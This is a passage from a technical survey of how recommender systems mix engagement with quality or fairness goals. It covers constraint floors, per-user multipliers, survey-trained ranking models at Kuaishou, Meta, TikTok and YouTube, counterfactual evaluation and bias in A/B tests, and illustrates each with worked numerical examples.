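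Agarwal, Chen and colleagues named the method "click shaping" in *Click shaping to optimize multiple objectives* (2011). It treated clicks, time spent and revenue as separate objectives and set minimums for some of them. The lecture describes a system that recalculates every ten minutes what share of each user segment's visits should go to each article. Editors wrote the 30 to 50 articles in the pool. In *Personalized click shaping through lagrangian duality for online recommendation* (2012), the same researchers used multipliers to choose articles for individuals instead of segments. This version significantly outperformed the segmented one on a large set of real data.

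LinkedIn used the method in production. The most prominent spot on its home page showed one of about ten widgets, such as a prompt to import an address book or endorse a colleague's skills. Hand-written rules had ranked the widgets the same way for everyone, often starting with the address book. Agarwal and colleagues replaced the rules with a system that maximized clicks while giving each widget about as many impressions as before.

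In March 2014, LinkedIn tested three versions on active users. The first gave each widget a single weight for all users. The second set impression floors but chose widgets for each user individually, and the third combined impression floors with click floors. The results below are measured relative to the old rules. W4 is a widget with a low click rate that was supposed to get 52% of impressions.

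| | One weight per widget | Impression floors | Impression and click floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall click rate | +36.6% | +43.8% | +51.3% |
| Clicks on W4 | +13% | +3% | +35% |
| Click rate of W4 | +16% | −13% | +24% |

The overall gains come mostly from replacing fixed rules with predictions about each person, so they don't show that floors can be added without reducing engagement. Comparing the last two versions doesn't isolate the effect of the click floors either, because the version that added them also dropped the impression floors for two popular widgets.

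Some widgets also missed their floors. One that was supposed to get 7% of impressions got 2.4% in the third version, and its clicks fell by 61%. It often had nothing to show, which the calculation didn't account for. A rule that stopped the page from repeating a widget too often caused further deviations.

These floors protected business goals. *Constrained Multi-Slot Optimization for Ranking Recommendations* (2016) also protects one, keeping revenue above a minimum while maximizing clicks on a feed, and Shah and colleagues' floors guarantee traffic to publishing partners. The mathematics would be the same for a values-based signal, but a company can measure impressions and revenue far more reliably than quality.

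### Meeting a floor cheaply

W4's click rate fell under the impression floors because the system met them by showing W4 mainly to people who rarely clicked on anything. This lost few clicks, since people who clicked often still saw a more popular widget. Agarwal and colleagues suspected this pattern and confirmed it by grouping users by their past click rates. Similarly, a floor on impressions of news or high-quality posts could result in showing them mostly to people who ignore them. The click floor partly corrected the problem by requiring the system to show W4 to people who would click on it.

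A floor on average quality has a related weakness. Suppose two readers, Ana and Ben, each have a feed with an engagement of 2.7 and a quality of 0.8, and the system could raise the quality of either feed to 1.6. This would lower Ana's engagement by 0.1 or Ben's by 0.3. To reach an average quality of 1.2, the system improves Ana's feed and leaves Ben's alone. This loses the least engagement, but Ben's engagement depends more on low-quality posts, and he may be the person the operator most wanted to help. Using the same quality weight for both readers, set between 0.125 and 0.375, would have produced the same result.

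If the floor applies to total quality, the system can also lose less engagement by placing P4 third, where it gets the least attention. The obvious remedy is to apply the floor to attention-weighted quality. With the weights from the section on interleaving and a floor of 0.6, the best feed is P1, P3, P4, which also drops P2. The field experiment on sponsored listings multiplied relevance by a position factor in this way.

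A team could meet a quality floor for its own page while making the site as a whole worse. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect at YouTube. The system it describes accounts for what people do after leaving a page without clicking on its recommendations, since they may find something better elsewhere on the site. When the engineers removed this part, the watch page's own recommendations contributed 0.2% more to YouTube's main satisfaction metric, but the metric as a whole fell by 0.46%.

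### Floors for the worst-served users

To protect Ben, the operator can set a minimum for each person as well as for the average. The system then ranks user u's posts by

E + (λ + λᵤ)Q

where λ is the price everyone shares and λᵤ is an extra price for that user. The extra price is zero for people who already get enough quality and rises for the others until they reach the minimum. An operator can also set floors for groups, such as speakers of a particular language, or for the average of the worst-served tenth of users.

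*Large scale multi-objective optimization* (Basu, Saha and Chatterjee, 2016) shows how to set a separate limit for each person at LinkedIn's scale. Earlier methods could handle only limits on totals, because separate limits for millions of people make the problem too large to solve at once. The new method first estimates the shared multiplier from a sample of users. Then, for each person, it sorts the items by adjusted score and solves a short equation for the personal multiplier. The paper's examples are upper limits, such as a maximum number of messages per person or complaints from English speakers, but the same algebra works for lower limits with the signs reversed.

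This protection reduces engagement. In the example with Ana and Ben, a floor on their combined average reduces total engagement by 0.1. If each person's average over time has to reach 1.2, both get the better feed half the time, and the reduction is 0.2. If every feed has to reach 1.2, both always get the better one, and the reduction is 0.4.

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, prefer goals that apply over time for similar reasons. They warn that enforcing fairness to users and creators at every step may significantly reduce short-term engagement. They suggest including fairness in the objective as a soft constraint, which the system can violate for a penalty. For quality, a minimum weekly average for each person would be a reasonable compromise, though it would still allow a day of low-quality content during an election or an emergency.

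Personal floors also depend heavily on the quality score. Where its predictions are less accurate, a person could get poor posts even though the model counts the floor as met. These floors change feeds most for people whose tastes differ most from the operator's idea of quality, so it matters more whose values the score reflects. And someone who uses a less common language may have too few good posts to reach a minimum set for everyone.

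### A floor for each playlist

Spotify has tested a method that sets a target for each list. *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems* (Moor, Kretschman et al., 2026) applies it to recommenders that build a playlist one track at a time, as a language model writes one word at a time. Each choice changes the relevance scores of the remaining tracks, so the system can't calculate the best list in advance.

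At each step, the system picks the track with the highest sum of relevance and λ times its contribution to the target. It then updates the multiplier:

λ = λ₀ × exp(−η × (contribution so far − contribution expected by now))

The starting value λ₀ is 1. Suppose η is 1 and a ten-track playlist needs three tracks from a designated group, so the expected pace is 0.3 per track. Picking a designated track cuts λ by about half, and picking any other track raises it by 35%. Because the rule compares each pick with that pace, λ starts to climb again even after the playlist has its three designated tracks.

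Moor and colleagues prove that a larger step size η tightens the limit on how far a playlist can fall short of its target, but a large η can sacrifice more relevance than necessary. In their offline tests, small steps worked better for low targets and large steps for high ones.

The live experiment covered about a million users in more than 150 countries and 600,000 personalized playlists. Compared with ranking for consumption alone, a fixed weight raised the designated tracks' share of streams by 3.60%, while the changing multiplier raised it by 5.44%. Skips rose by 0.42% with the fixed weight and 0.16% with the changing multiplier, which did not reduce the minutes people played. In the offline analysis, the changing multiplier put slightly more designated tracks in first place and fewer further down, rather than hiding them at the bottom.

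Moor and colleagues don't identify the designated tracks, citing sensitivity, so the result is evidence about the method, not about any particular value. A higher average share also doesn't show how many playlists met their targets.

### Keeping the trade-off stable when the ranker changes

A fixed weight can stop working when engineers change another part of the system. Suppose the five-post feed uses a weight of λ = 0.5 and shows P1, P3 and P4, with a quality of 1.6. A new model then doubles every engagement score without changing their order. P4 now appears only if λ is above 0.75, so the feed returns to P1, P2 and P3. Quality falls by half even though λ has not changed. A quality floor of 1.6 would have made the system raise λ.

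In *Multi-objective relevance ranking*, a paper on product search at Amazon, Momma, Bagheri Garakani and Sun (2019) wrote that constraints let a company retrain its models automatically, without choosing new weights by hand. YouTube also had to keep choosing new weights for its Learned Ranking Function, which combines predictions of what viewers will do into a single score for each video. The first version used fixed weights to combine the main objective, a measure of long-term user satisfaction, with secondary ones. Wu and colleagues found that they often had to search for new weights after adding a feature or changing the model's design.

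The solution is to recalculate the weights during training. The system occasionally puts a randomly chosen candidate video at the top of the page and records the response, which gives it data less biased by its own ranking. It then measures the correlation between the combined score and each secondary reward on these videos. Engineers set a minimum correlation for each secondary objective, and the system finds the smallest weights that meet these minimums, so that the main objective changes as little as possible. This means solving a quadratic equation if there is one secondary objective; if there are several, the system applies the minimums one after another.

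Before the change, one alteration to the model's design moved a secondary metric by 13.15%. Afterward, the same alteration moved it by 1.46%, which Wu and colleagues consider small for that metric. The difference is large, but this is one example, and they don't name the metric.

The method stabilizes the trade-off but does not guarantee any level of quality. A correlation measures whether the score ranks better videos above worse ones, so it can stay the same while every candidate gets worse. YouTube tuned the constraint settings through live experiments, so people still had to decide how much each secondary objective should count.

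Using the method for a values-based signal would require quality measurements on the randomly promoted videos. Those videos get many clicks but few survey answers, so the measured correlation, and the weights that depend on it, would be noisy. The system would probably have to use predicted answers instead, and the reliability of the floor would then be limited by the accuracy of the model that predicts them.

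## Training a ranking model on scarce quality labels

A reserved place, a blended score and a quality floor all need an existing quality score. If quality means viewers' satisfaction, a model first has to learn that score from survey answers. Some companies train one model on these answers together with clicks and watch time, so a few answers compete with an enormous amount of engagement data.

As noted earlier, the Chinese company Kuaishou gets less than one survey answer per 10,000 views on its short-video service. Every view produces engagement labels, since even a quick swipe shows how long someone watched. *KuaiLive-M3* (2026), a dataset for research on recommending live streams, has a higher proportion of survey answers, but still only 25,403 for 35.8 million records of what people played, or about one per 1,400. Adding those answers consistently improved the models tested on it. But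 SAQRec, a method designed to use survey answers, did no better than the best model trained on behavior alone, which *KuaiLive-M3* attributes to the shortage of answers.

### How engagement labels dominate a shared model

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. A model that learns from both kinds of label has a loss with two terms:

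L = engagement errors + w × survey errors

Unlike the quality weight λ, which reorders the feed as soon as it is changed, the training weight w affects the feed only through further training.

Suppose the two tasks share one parameter, θ. The engagement errors are smallest at θ = 0 and the survey errors at θ = 1. With squared errors, 10,000 views and one survey answer, the loss is

L(θ) = 10,000θ² + w(θ − 1)²

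which is lowest at θ = w / (10,000 + w). If w is 1, θ is about 0.0001, and the model behaves almost as if nobody had answered the survey. Raising w to 10,000 moves θ to 0.5, but one accidental tap then counts as much as 10,000 views.

Companies also update these models continually. If each update uses 1,000 views, about nine in ten updates contain no survey answer, and each of those pulls θ back toward zero. With a large w, θ jumps whenever an update includes an answer and then drifts back.

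Real models have far more parameters, and many of them can serve both tasks well. The tasks conflict only on parameters where they need different values, but those are also the parameters where survey answers can add the most.

### Kuaishou's separate route for survey answers

Kuaishou's final ranking model is a neural network that learns to combine predictions of clicks, watch time, likes and other actions, instead of using a fixed weighted sum. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* describes EASQ, a method for training this network on survey answers as well.

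Viewers can answer the survey with one tap, choosing "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". It appears only after they have watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so they have seen enough to judge. As a result, the model gets no survey answers about most videos that people swipe away at once.

EASQ first adds a small module for the survey answers. The lower part of the main model multiplies its input x by a large matrix W. The module adds a second product, BAx, where A and B are narrow matrices. If W had 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it would contain a million parameters, while A and B together would contain 16,000 at a rank of 8. This technique, called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), suits scarce labels because there are fewer parameters to learn.

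The model then splits into a main branch, which produces the ranking score, and a satisfaction branch. Both receive Wx + BAx, but training updates W using only engagement errors, and A and B using only survey errors. In the earlier example, this would replace the shared θ with two parameters, so the 10,000 views could no longer pull the survey's parameter back to zero.

Each branch also has its own "expert" networks and a gate that sets how much each expert contributes for a given input. The main branch learns from pairs of videos in which one did better on engagement, and the satisfaction branch learns from pairs in which one got a better survey answer.

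Finally, a preference loss pulls the ranking score toward the survey answers. Let y be a video's ranking score and s its satisfaction score, and let + and − mark the videos with the better and worse answers. The loss is

−log σ(0.1 × [log(y₊ / s₊) − log(y₋ / s₋)])

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training reduces this loss by raising y₊ relative to y₋. The formula comes from direct preference optimization, a method for training language models on pairs of responses. That method normally compares the model with a frozen earlier copy, which would soon be out of date in a ranker that updates continually, so EASQ uses the satisfaction branch instead.

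Suppose the satisfaction branch scores two videos 0.8 and 0.2, while the main branch gives both 0.5. The loss pushes the main branch's scores apart. If they were already 0.9 and 0.1, the push (on a logarithmic scale) would be only about a tenth weaker. The loss therefore keeps pushing after the two branches agree, and its training weight has to keep it in check. The total loss is

L = engagement loss + w₁ × survey loss + w₂ × preference loss

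The live feed sorts videos by the main branch's score alone, so the operator has no separate quality weight to adjust and would have to retrain the model to change the survey's influence.

### Results of the seven-day test

Kuaishou tested EASQ for seven days in two settings on its platform, using 5.1% of the main traffic. The changes below are relative to the existing model.

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
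|---|---|---|
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Comments | +0.179% | +0.978% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |

Satisfaction and engagement both rose, but the existing model lacked both EASQ's survey labels and its extra networks, so some of the gain may come from the larger network.

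Offline tests give better evidence that the separate route helps. Each model received a score from 0 to 1 for how well the top five items in its ranking matched survey answers. In the first setting, a model that simply added the answers to its training scored 0.335, one with an extra output for predicting them scored 0.348, and EASQ scored 0.373. The models finished in the same order in the second setting. Removing any part of EASQ also lowered its score. The drop was largest without the low-rank module, and smaller without the preference loss or with single networks in place of the groups of experts.

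Raising the weight on the preference loss improved the model's predictions of survey answers at first, but past a certain point it made them worse. This is presumably because the model learned less from the engagement data that help it generalize.

### Bias and noise in the engagement labels

Most of EASQ's training still relies on engagement, which can misrepresent satisfaction. In *Uncertainty as Remedy*, a follow-up from Kuaishou, Shao, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this mismatch "satisfaction label bias". It occurs when engagement predictions rank two videos in a different order than the viewer's satisfaction would. One video may have a higher predicted watch time and the other a higher predicted chance of a like, and a model that treats both predictions as correct labels has to compromise between them.

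Their method gives each video an average score μ and a variance σ², which is larger when the engagement predictions disagree. The probability that video i should rank above video j is

Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If the averages differ by 0.5, the probability is 84% when the variances add up to 0.25 but only 69% when they add up to 1. Training then gives more weight to the uncertain pairs, which are harder to get right.

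The method needs no survey answers beyond those EASQ already uses, so Shao and colleagues could check it against survey answers. Across 3 million samples, the model's uncertainty correlated at 0.65 with the mismatch between engagement and survey answers. Adding the method to EASQ improved the top-five match with survey answers by 8.7%. In a seven-day live test against EASQ, likes rose by 1.35% and the retention measure by 0.015%, but the published results of that test include no survey measure. It is also unclear why the method works as well as it does, because giving a disputed pair more weight does not show which video the viewer would prefer.

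The follow-up also provides evidence that EASQ moves the ranking away from engagement. EASQ's ranking matched engagement less closely on seven of eight measures than the ranking from EMER, the engagement-only model it builds on. For clicks, agreement fell from 0.706 to 0.672, where 0.5 is chance. Yet people engaged more in EASQ's live test, possibly because the survey answers corrected errors in the engagement predictions.

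In *DrEM*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that errors in engagement predictions can affect a ranker twice, because the final model uses the predictions both as inputs and as the source of its training labels. If two videos have predicted like rates of 3.0% and 3.1%, a small error can reverse their order. *DrEM* estimates the chance of a reversal for each pair and corrects the loss accordingly. At a 20% chance, it multiplies the loss for the predicted order by 1.33 and subtracts 0.33 times the loss for the opposite order, which cancels the effect of reversals on average. This corrects for noise in the predictions but not for the bias of using likes to measure quality, which would remain even if the predictions were perfect.

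YouTube Shorts pools its evidence, which is almost the opposite of EASQ's approach. In *Mend the Measurement Gap*, Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026) treat watch time, likes, dislikes and survey answers as noisy measurements of one hidden state. The model first predicts what it can of a person's behavior from the video's length, the person's habits and the session, then uses the hidden state to explain the rest. That state has three parts: how much the person watches, how actively they respond, and whether the response is positive or negative. The ranking score leaves out the second part because a tendency to respond doesn't show that someone liked the video.

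When a view has no survey answer, the training loss skips the survey term instead of counting the missing answer as a "no". Answers are still scarce, though, so behavior probably still determines most of the hidden state. In a 14-day test, the model raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%. Chang and colleagues don't define that measure, so it is hard to know how much of it reflects what viewers say.

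### Separate models for survey answers

A company can avoid the competition for shared parameters by training a separate model on the survey answers. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a model at TikTok, which adds the model's weighted predictions to the ranking score. TikTok asks viewers whether they liked a video and, in another survey, whether it was appropriate for the platform. A second model estimates each person's chance of responding, and training gives more weight to answers from people who rarely respond. An answer from someone with a 1% chance of responding counts five times as much as one from someone with a 5% chance. After launch, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%.

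A separate model has to learn about a huge number of people and videos from few examples. Meta's model for Facebook Reels has less to learn because it starts from the main ranking model's engagement predictions. A lightweight layer combines those predictions with some information about the viewer and the video to estimate how likely the video is to match the viewer's interests.

Meta compared the layer with its earlier rules for identifying people's interests:

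| | Earlier rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of videos marked as matches that were matches) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall (share of actual matches found) | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy (share of all videos classified correctly) | 59.5% | 71.5% |

Together, these figures imply that about 39% of the videos were matches. The old rules were therefore only modestly better than picking videos at random, and slightly less accurate than marking every video as a non-match. The new model is much better, though more than a third of the videos it marks as matches are not matches.

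In live tests with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Violations of Meta's content rules fell by only 0.34%, which is consistent with a signal that measures interest rather than harm. Meta gives no figure for the gain in retention.

### Asking people whether they will come back

In *Retentive Relevance*, another Meta team (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) wrote a survey question to predict retention. It asked viewers how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. The team compared it with two other questions, which asked whether the video matched the viewer's interests and whether it was worth their time. Each question went to a separate sample and got between 58,000 and 77,000 answers across 18 countries.

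The researchers then tried to predict who would return the next day. A model that used people's past activity, their behavior that day and information about the content was right 78.0% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83.0%. Adding the interest answer (78.2%) or the "worth your time" answer (78.0%) did not improve it significantly.

However, the answer may depend more on the person than on the video. Someone who already plans to open the app tomorrow will probably say they are likely to return, whatever they have just watched. Controlling for past activity removes only some of this effect. To rank videos, the platform needs to know which one would make a given person most likely to return, and predicting which people return doesn't show that.

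To use the survey in the feed, the team trained a simple model to predict the answers. Videos with a predicted chance of a positive answer above 0.76 get a fixed boost. Those below 0.38 are demoted in proportion to their distance from that threshold, and those in between keep their scores. The team chose the upper threshold so that 80% of boosts would be correct, but accepted 60% for demotions. Leaving neutral answers aside, about four in ten demoted videos may be ones the viewer would have rated positively.

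The 14-day test produced these changes, with 95% confidence intervals:

| | Change |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% ± 0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169% ± 0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188% ± 0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% ± 0.11 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% ± 1.3 |

The drop in reports is clear, but the gain in sessions is about one extra session per 3,300, and its confidence interval nearly reaches zero. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day predictions and a two-week test don't establish longer-term value to users.

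### How much a score built from engagement predictions can add

The real survey answers improved next-day predictions by five percentage points, but a live feed has to use predicted answers for nearly every view. The platform computes these from data it already has, including engagement predictions, so they can't contain all the information in a real answer.

A simplified version of the Reels model shows the limit. Suppose the survey model used nothing but engagement predictions p and, like the model in *Retentive Relevance*, added them up with learned weights v. Adding λ times that sum to the ranking score gives

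(w₁ + λv₁)p₁ + (w₂ + λv₂)p₂ + … + (wₙ + λvₙ)pₙ

This is the original formula with different weights. The survey would help the company choose those weights, but a false story and an accurate one with the same predicted likes, shares and watch time would still get the same score. The survey could separate them only if the model had other inputs. Both Meta models have some, such as information about the content, and the models' independence from engagement depends on how much those inputs contribute.

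Bakhshi and colleagues argue that their survey carries distinct information because its mutual information with every engagement signal was below 0.15. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. This limit is less strict than it looks, because for two variables that follow a joint bell curve, 0.15 in natural units corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. Several engagement signals together could also predict a survey answer much better than any one alone.

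### The case that satisfaction and retention agree

Companies argue that people return to a service that satisfies them, so a better measure of satisfaction should serve both users and the business. Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, quoted in Social Media Today, warns that ranking can promote the "car crash we can't look away from" and contrasts this with what people say when asked afterward. If people regret some of what they watch and eventually leave because of it, surveys can reveal a problem that watch time doesn't. Bakhshi and colleagues go further and conclude that this kind of optimization can resolve long-standing trade-offs between growth and responsibility.

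The live results all support the basic argument, though the effects are small. At Kuaishou and in both Meta projects, viewers gave better feedback and engaged more, and the companies reported higher retention. TikTok found a strong correlation between the share of viewers who said they liked a video and the number of people active each day. In long-term tests, an improvement to its survey model raised retention by 0.01%.

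The companies chose their satisfaction measures partly for this agreement, though. Bakhshi and colleagues designed their question to predict return visits and favored it because it predicted them better than the alternatives did. Kuaishou validated its survey by checking that satisfied viewers also engaged more. In *SaFRO* (2026), a system for short-video search, the "satisfaction" score doesn't come from a survey. It is zero if the user had to rephrase the search, and otherwise depends partly on whether the user came back. A gain in retention after optimizing such a score shows that the method works, but it can't show that retention agrees with an independent idea of satisfaction.

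Companies also have less reason to launch or publish a system that makes people happier but less likely to return. And seven or fourteen days may be too short for people's habits to change. So the published successes are weak evidence of how often satisfaction and retention conflict.

A company that chooses surveys to improve retention could miss their other benefits. The "worth your time" question did not improve next-day predictions in Meta's comparison, so a team that judged surveys by that test would have dropped it. But Facebook reduced views of misinformation when it used this kind of survey to rank political posts.

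## Estimating what a mixture would do

Before a platform adds a quality term, a floor or a reserved place, it needs a rough estimate of how much engagement it will lose and how much quality it will gain. The bell-curve formulas for score blending give a first guess, but they assume posts and people don't change. A company can improve on that guess by analyzing records of past sessions or by running a live test. Analyzing records costs little and can't harm users, but the records cover only what the old feed showed. A live test captures real reactions, though often from too few people or over too short a time.

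### Reweighting past sessions

Counterfactual evaluation estimates how a ranking rule would have performed if the platform had used it. The basic method, inverse propensity scoring, needs a log of sessions in which the rule in use chose partly at random, along with the probability of each choice.

Let x be the situation in a session, such as the user and the time of day, and let a be what the feed showed. The old rule shows a with probability π₀(a | x), and the new rule would show it with probability π(a | x). If r(x, a) is the average reward, such as the chance of a click, the new rule earns on average

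Σₐ π(a | x) × r(x, a)

The log can't supply this sum directly, because it contains choices in the old rule's proportions. But multiplying and dividing each term by π₀ doesn't change its value:

Σₐ π₀(a | x) × [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] × r(x, a)

This is an average over the old rule's choices, with each reward multiplied by the ratio of the new probability to the old one. For n logged sessions, the estimate is therefore

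V = (1/n) × (w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ), where wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Statisticians call the old probability the propensity, and dividing by it gives the method its name.

Suppose a news app logged 1,000 sessions and showed a curated item in a random 10% of them. The average reward was 0.30 in the 100 sessions with a curated item and 0.40 in the other 900, or 0.39 overall. The app now considers showing a curated item in 20% of sessions. Each session that had one gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.1 = 2, and each of the others gets 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89. The estimate is

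[100 × 2 × 0.30 + 900 × (0.8 / 0.9) × 0.40] / 1,000 = 0.38

Doubling the share of curated items would thus lower the average reward by about 0.01.

The result depends on using the right probabilities. Suppose half the sessions came from regular news readers, who saw a curated item 18% of the time, and half from everyone else, who saw one 2% of the time. The 100 curated sessions then include 90 from news readers and 10 from other people. Suppose also that the average reward was 0.32 in the news readers' curated sessions, 0.12 in the other curated sessions, and 0.40 for both groups without a curated item. The average across the curated sessions is still 0.30, and an analyst who used 10% for everybody would again get 0.38. With the correct probabilities, the estimate falls to 0.364. The new rule would show curated items to many more people who don't want them, and the old log contains only ten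 curated sessions from that group.

The estimate also becomes less certain as the new rule moves away from the old one. If each reward is either 0 or 1 and the old rule chose at random in the same way for everyone, the variance is

Var(V) = (1/n) × [Σₐ π(a)² × r(a) / π₀(a) − V²]

The new probability enters as a square, so a choice that was rare under the old rule and common under the new one adds a great deal of variance. For the first version of the example:

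| Sessions with a curated item | Weight on each logged curated session | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (as logged) | 1 | 0.39 | 0.015 |
| 20% | 2 | 0.38 | 0.016 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.35 | 0.027 |
| 100% | 10 | 0.30 | 0.054 |

At 100%, only 100 sessions contribute to the estimate, and its variance is about 12 times that of the logged average. Even the step from 10% to 20% is hard to judge, because the estimated loss of 0.01 has a standard error of about 0.006. Analysts often cap very large weights, which reduces the estimate's variance but biases it.

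Whole feeds are harder to evaluate than single items. Five posts can fill three places in 60 different orders. If the old feed had picked an order at random, a new rule that always shows one order would match what the old feed showed in about one session in 60, and each matching session would have a weight of 60. With 1,000 candidates for the same three places, there are nearly a billion orders. Analysts commonly assume that people's response to a post depends only on the post and its position, which lets them reweight posts instead of feeds. That assumption fails if a serious article gets fewer clicks next to a celebrity video than next to another serious article.

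If the old rule never showed an item, the item's propensity is zero and its weight is undefined. The log contains no reactions to the item, so reweighting can't estimate its reward. The formula still returns a number. Suppose the app had never shown curated items and its average reward was 0.40. For a rule that shows them in 20% of sessions, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32, as if every session with a curated item had earned nothing. If rewards can range from 0 to 1, the true value could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.52. One safeguard is to check whether the weights average about 1, and here they average 0.8.

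Most feeds have this problem for most items, because they sort by score instead of choosing at random. YouTube occasionally puts a random candidate at the top, which provides some coverage, but only of videos that retrieval has already found. A model can fill the gaps by predicting reactions to an item from reactions to similar items. The estimate is then only as good as the model, which has learned mainly from items the old feed favored.

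The same weights can estimate any outcome in the log, including survey answers, but the log may contain too few answers to use. At Kuaishou's rate of less than one answer per 10,000 views, a million views would yield fewer than 100 answers. If a tenth of the views were of curated items, probably fewer than ten answers would be about them.

### Spotify's mixture of relevance and fairness

In an early application to a mixture, Mehrotra, McInerney and colleagues at Spotify used logged data to estimate how satisfied listeners would be if the service chose sets of tracks partly for relevance and partly for fairness to artists (*Towards a Fair Marketplace*, 2018). A set counted as fairer if its artists came from a wider range of popularity levels.

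The study compared several ways of combining relevance and fairness. An interpolated policy picked the set with the highest weighted average of the two, which is score blending. A probabilistic policy chose by relevance some of the time and by fairness the rest of the time, which is similar to reserving a share of places. A third policy picked the fairest set above a minimum relevance, which is constrained optimization with the floor on relevance.

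According to *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of the field, very few highly relevant sets were also very fair. Choosing by relevance alone gave the highest estimated satisfaction, and choosing by fairness alone reduced it by 35%. The policy with a relevance floor kept satisfaction highest but achieved the least fairness of the three at the same setting. One would expect this if few fair sets could pass the floor.

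Mehrotra and colleagues also varied the mixture by listener, according to each person's tolerance for fair content. These adaptive policies satisfied listeners more than a single mixture did, and average fairness stayed relatively high. *Fairness in Ranking* treats this as an example of how fairness and relevance need not conflict. The 35% loss suggests that they do conflict for many listeners, and that the adaptive policies worked by giving fair sets mainly to people who liked them. This suits artists, who gain listeners either way, but it would suit a news feed less well, because the people who most needed a better mixture might get the least of it.

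The study is eight years old, and its satisfaction figures are estimates from a log, so they leave out any change in listeners' tastes or artists' behavior. Recent papers more often follow an offline test with a live one, but the two tests tend to measure different things. Kuaishou, for example, checked EASQ's ranking against survey answers before the live test. This check measured how well the model ordered videos but didn't estimate how much satisfaction or watch time would change.

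*NEXT* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides another example from Meta, although its signal is not about values. The system works out what a viewer might logically want to see next, such as the second part of a story. In an offline test on 1,000 videos, a language model acting as judge gave high ratings to 3.3% more outputs from this system than from the general-purpose model Meta had started with. In the live test, adding the system raised watch time by 0.53%. The offline test compared two versions of the model, while the live test compared having the system with not having it, so the offline result couldn't have predicted the live one.

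### Two feeds that learn from each other

A live test, or A/B test, randomly assigns some users to a new feed (the treatment group) and others to the old one (the control group). The difference between the groups equals the effect of a full launch only if neither group's feed affects the other's. Recommenders often violate this condition because a shared model trains on data from both groups.

Suppose reserved places would raise the share of news in people's viewing from 4% to 8% after a full launch. During the test, the treatment group's clicks on news also train the model that serves the control group. If the control group's share rises to 5%, the measured gain is at most 3 percentage points instead of 4.

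Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this error "symbiosis bias". They found signs of it on a large industrial recommender, in a test that gave users in some countries a feed favoring recently published content. Among the control countries, engagement with recent content was higher where viewing overlapped more with that of the treated countries, but overlap made almost no difference among the treated countries. The evidence is a before-and-after comparison between countries, which the researchers acknowledge is not fully rigorous.

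In *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, Si (2023) simulated a test of a changed weight. A video platform ranks by

α × predicted chance of finishing the video + predicted viewing time

and compares α = 9 with α = 10. Short videos are easier to finish and long ones keep people watching, so each formula produces a different mix of videos, and the pooled training data match neither. Over 100 simulated tests with 1.28 million users each, the standard test misjudged the change in the share of short videos by an average of 1.8 percentage points. Its standard error was only 0.1 points, so the wrong answer would have looked very precise. Freezing the models during the test still left an error of 1.1 points.

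Shared data can even make the worse algorithm look better. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves this for simple algorithms that learn by trial which item is best. One of them always picks the item with the best record so far. On its own, it can settle on a mediocre item and lose some reward with every later user. When it shares data with an algorithm that sometimes tries other items, it learns from those trials without losing reward on them. Its expected total loss then stays below a fixed amount however long the test runs, and it beats the exploring algorithm. It would lose this benefit after a full launch, because it would have no other algorithm to learn from.

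This reversal doesn't happen if the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too much. A test of a quality mixture might show the reversal, since showing curated items is partly a way of trying unfamiliar content, and the control group's feed can use the resulting data. But the proof covers algorithms that optimize for the same reward, so it applies to a quality mixture only by analogy.

The paper also proposes a check that fits how companies normally launch features, which is to give the apparent winner a growing share of the traffic. If the average result across all users gets worse as that share increases, the test has probably picked the wrong algorithm.

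### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

In one live test, the recommender's learning may have mattered more than the content the platform promoted. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a 2022 campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m. for eight days, the platform added a fixed bonus to these videos' ranking scores for a random tenth of its users. The bonus stopped for each user once one of the videos had appeared. People saw about 400 videos a day on average, so the change affected at most about one recommendation in 400.

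The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. Compared with the control group, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Total use then stayed 0.8–1.0% higher for six weeks before the difference disappeared, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues argue that the reminders revealed an interest in celebrity-related entertainment that the recommender had underestimated, and that the recommender updated its estimates of these users' interests. The treatment group's feeds changed for weeks after the bonus ended, with more games, anime and sports and less current affairs. A change that lasted for weeks fits this explanation better than it fits a brief novelty effect. But the researchers inferred the mechanism from what people were shown and what they watched, without observing the model's updates.

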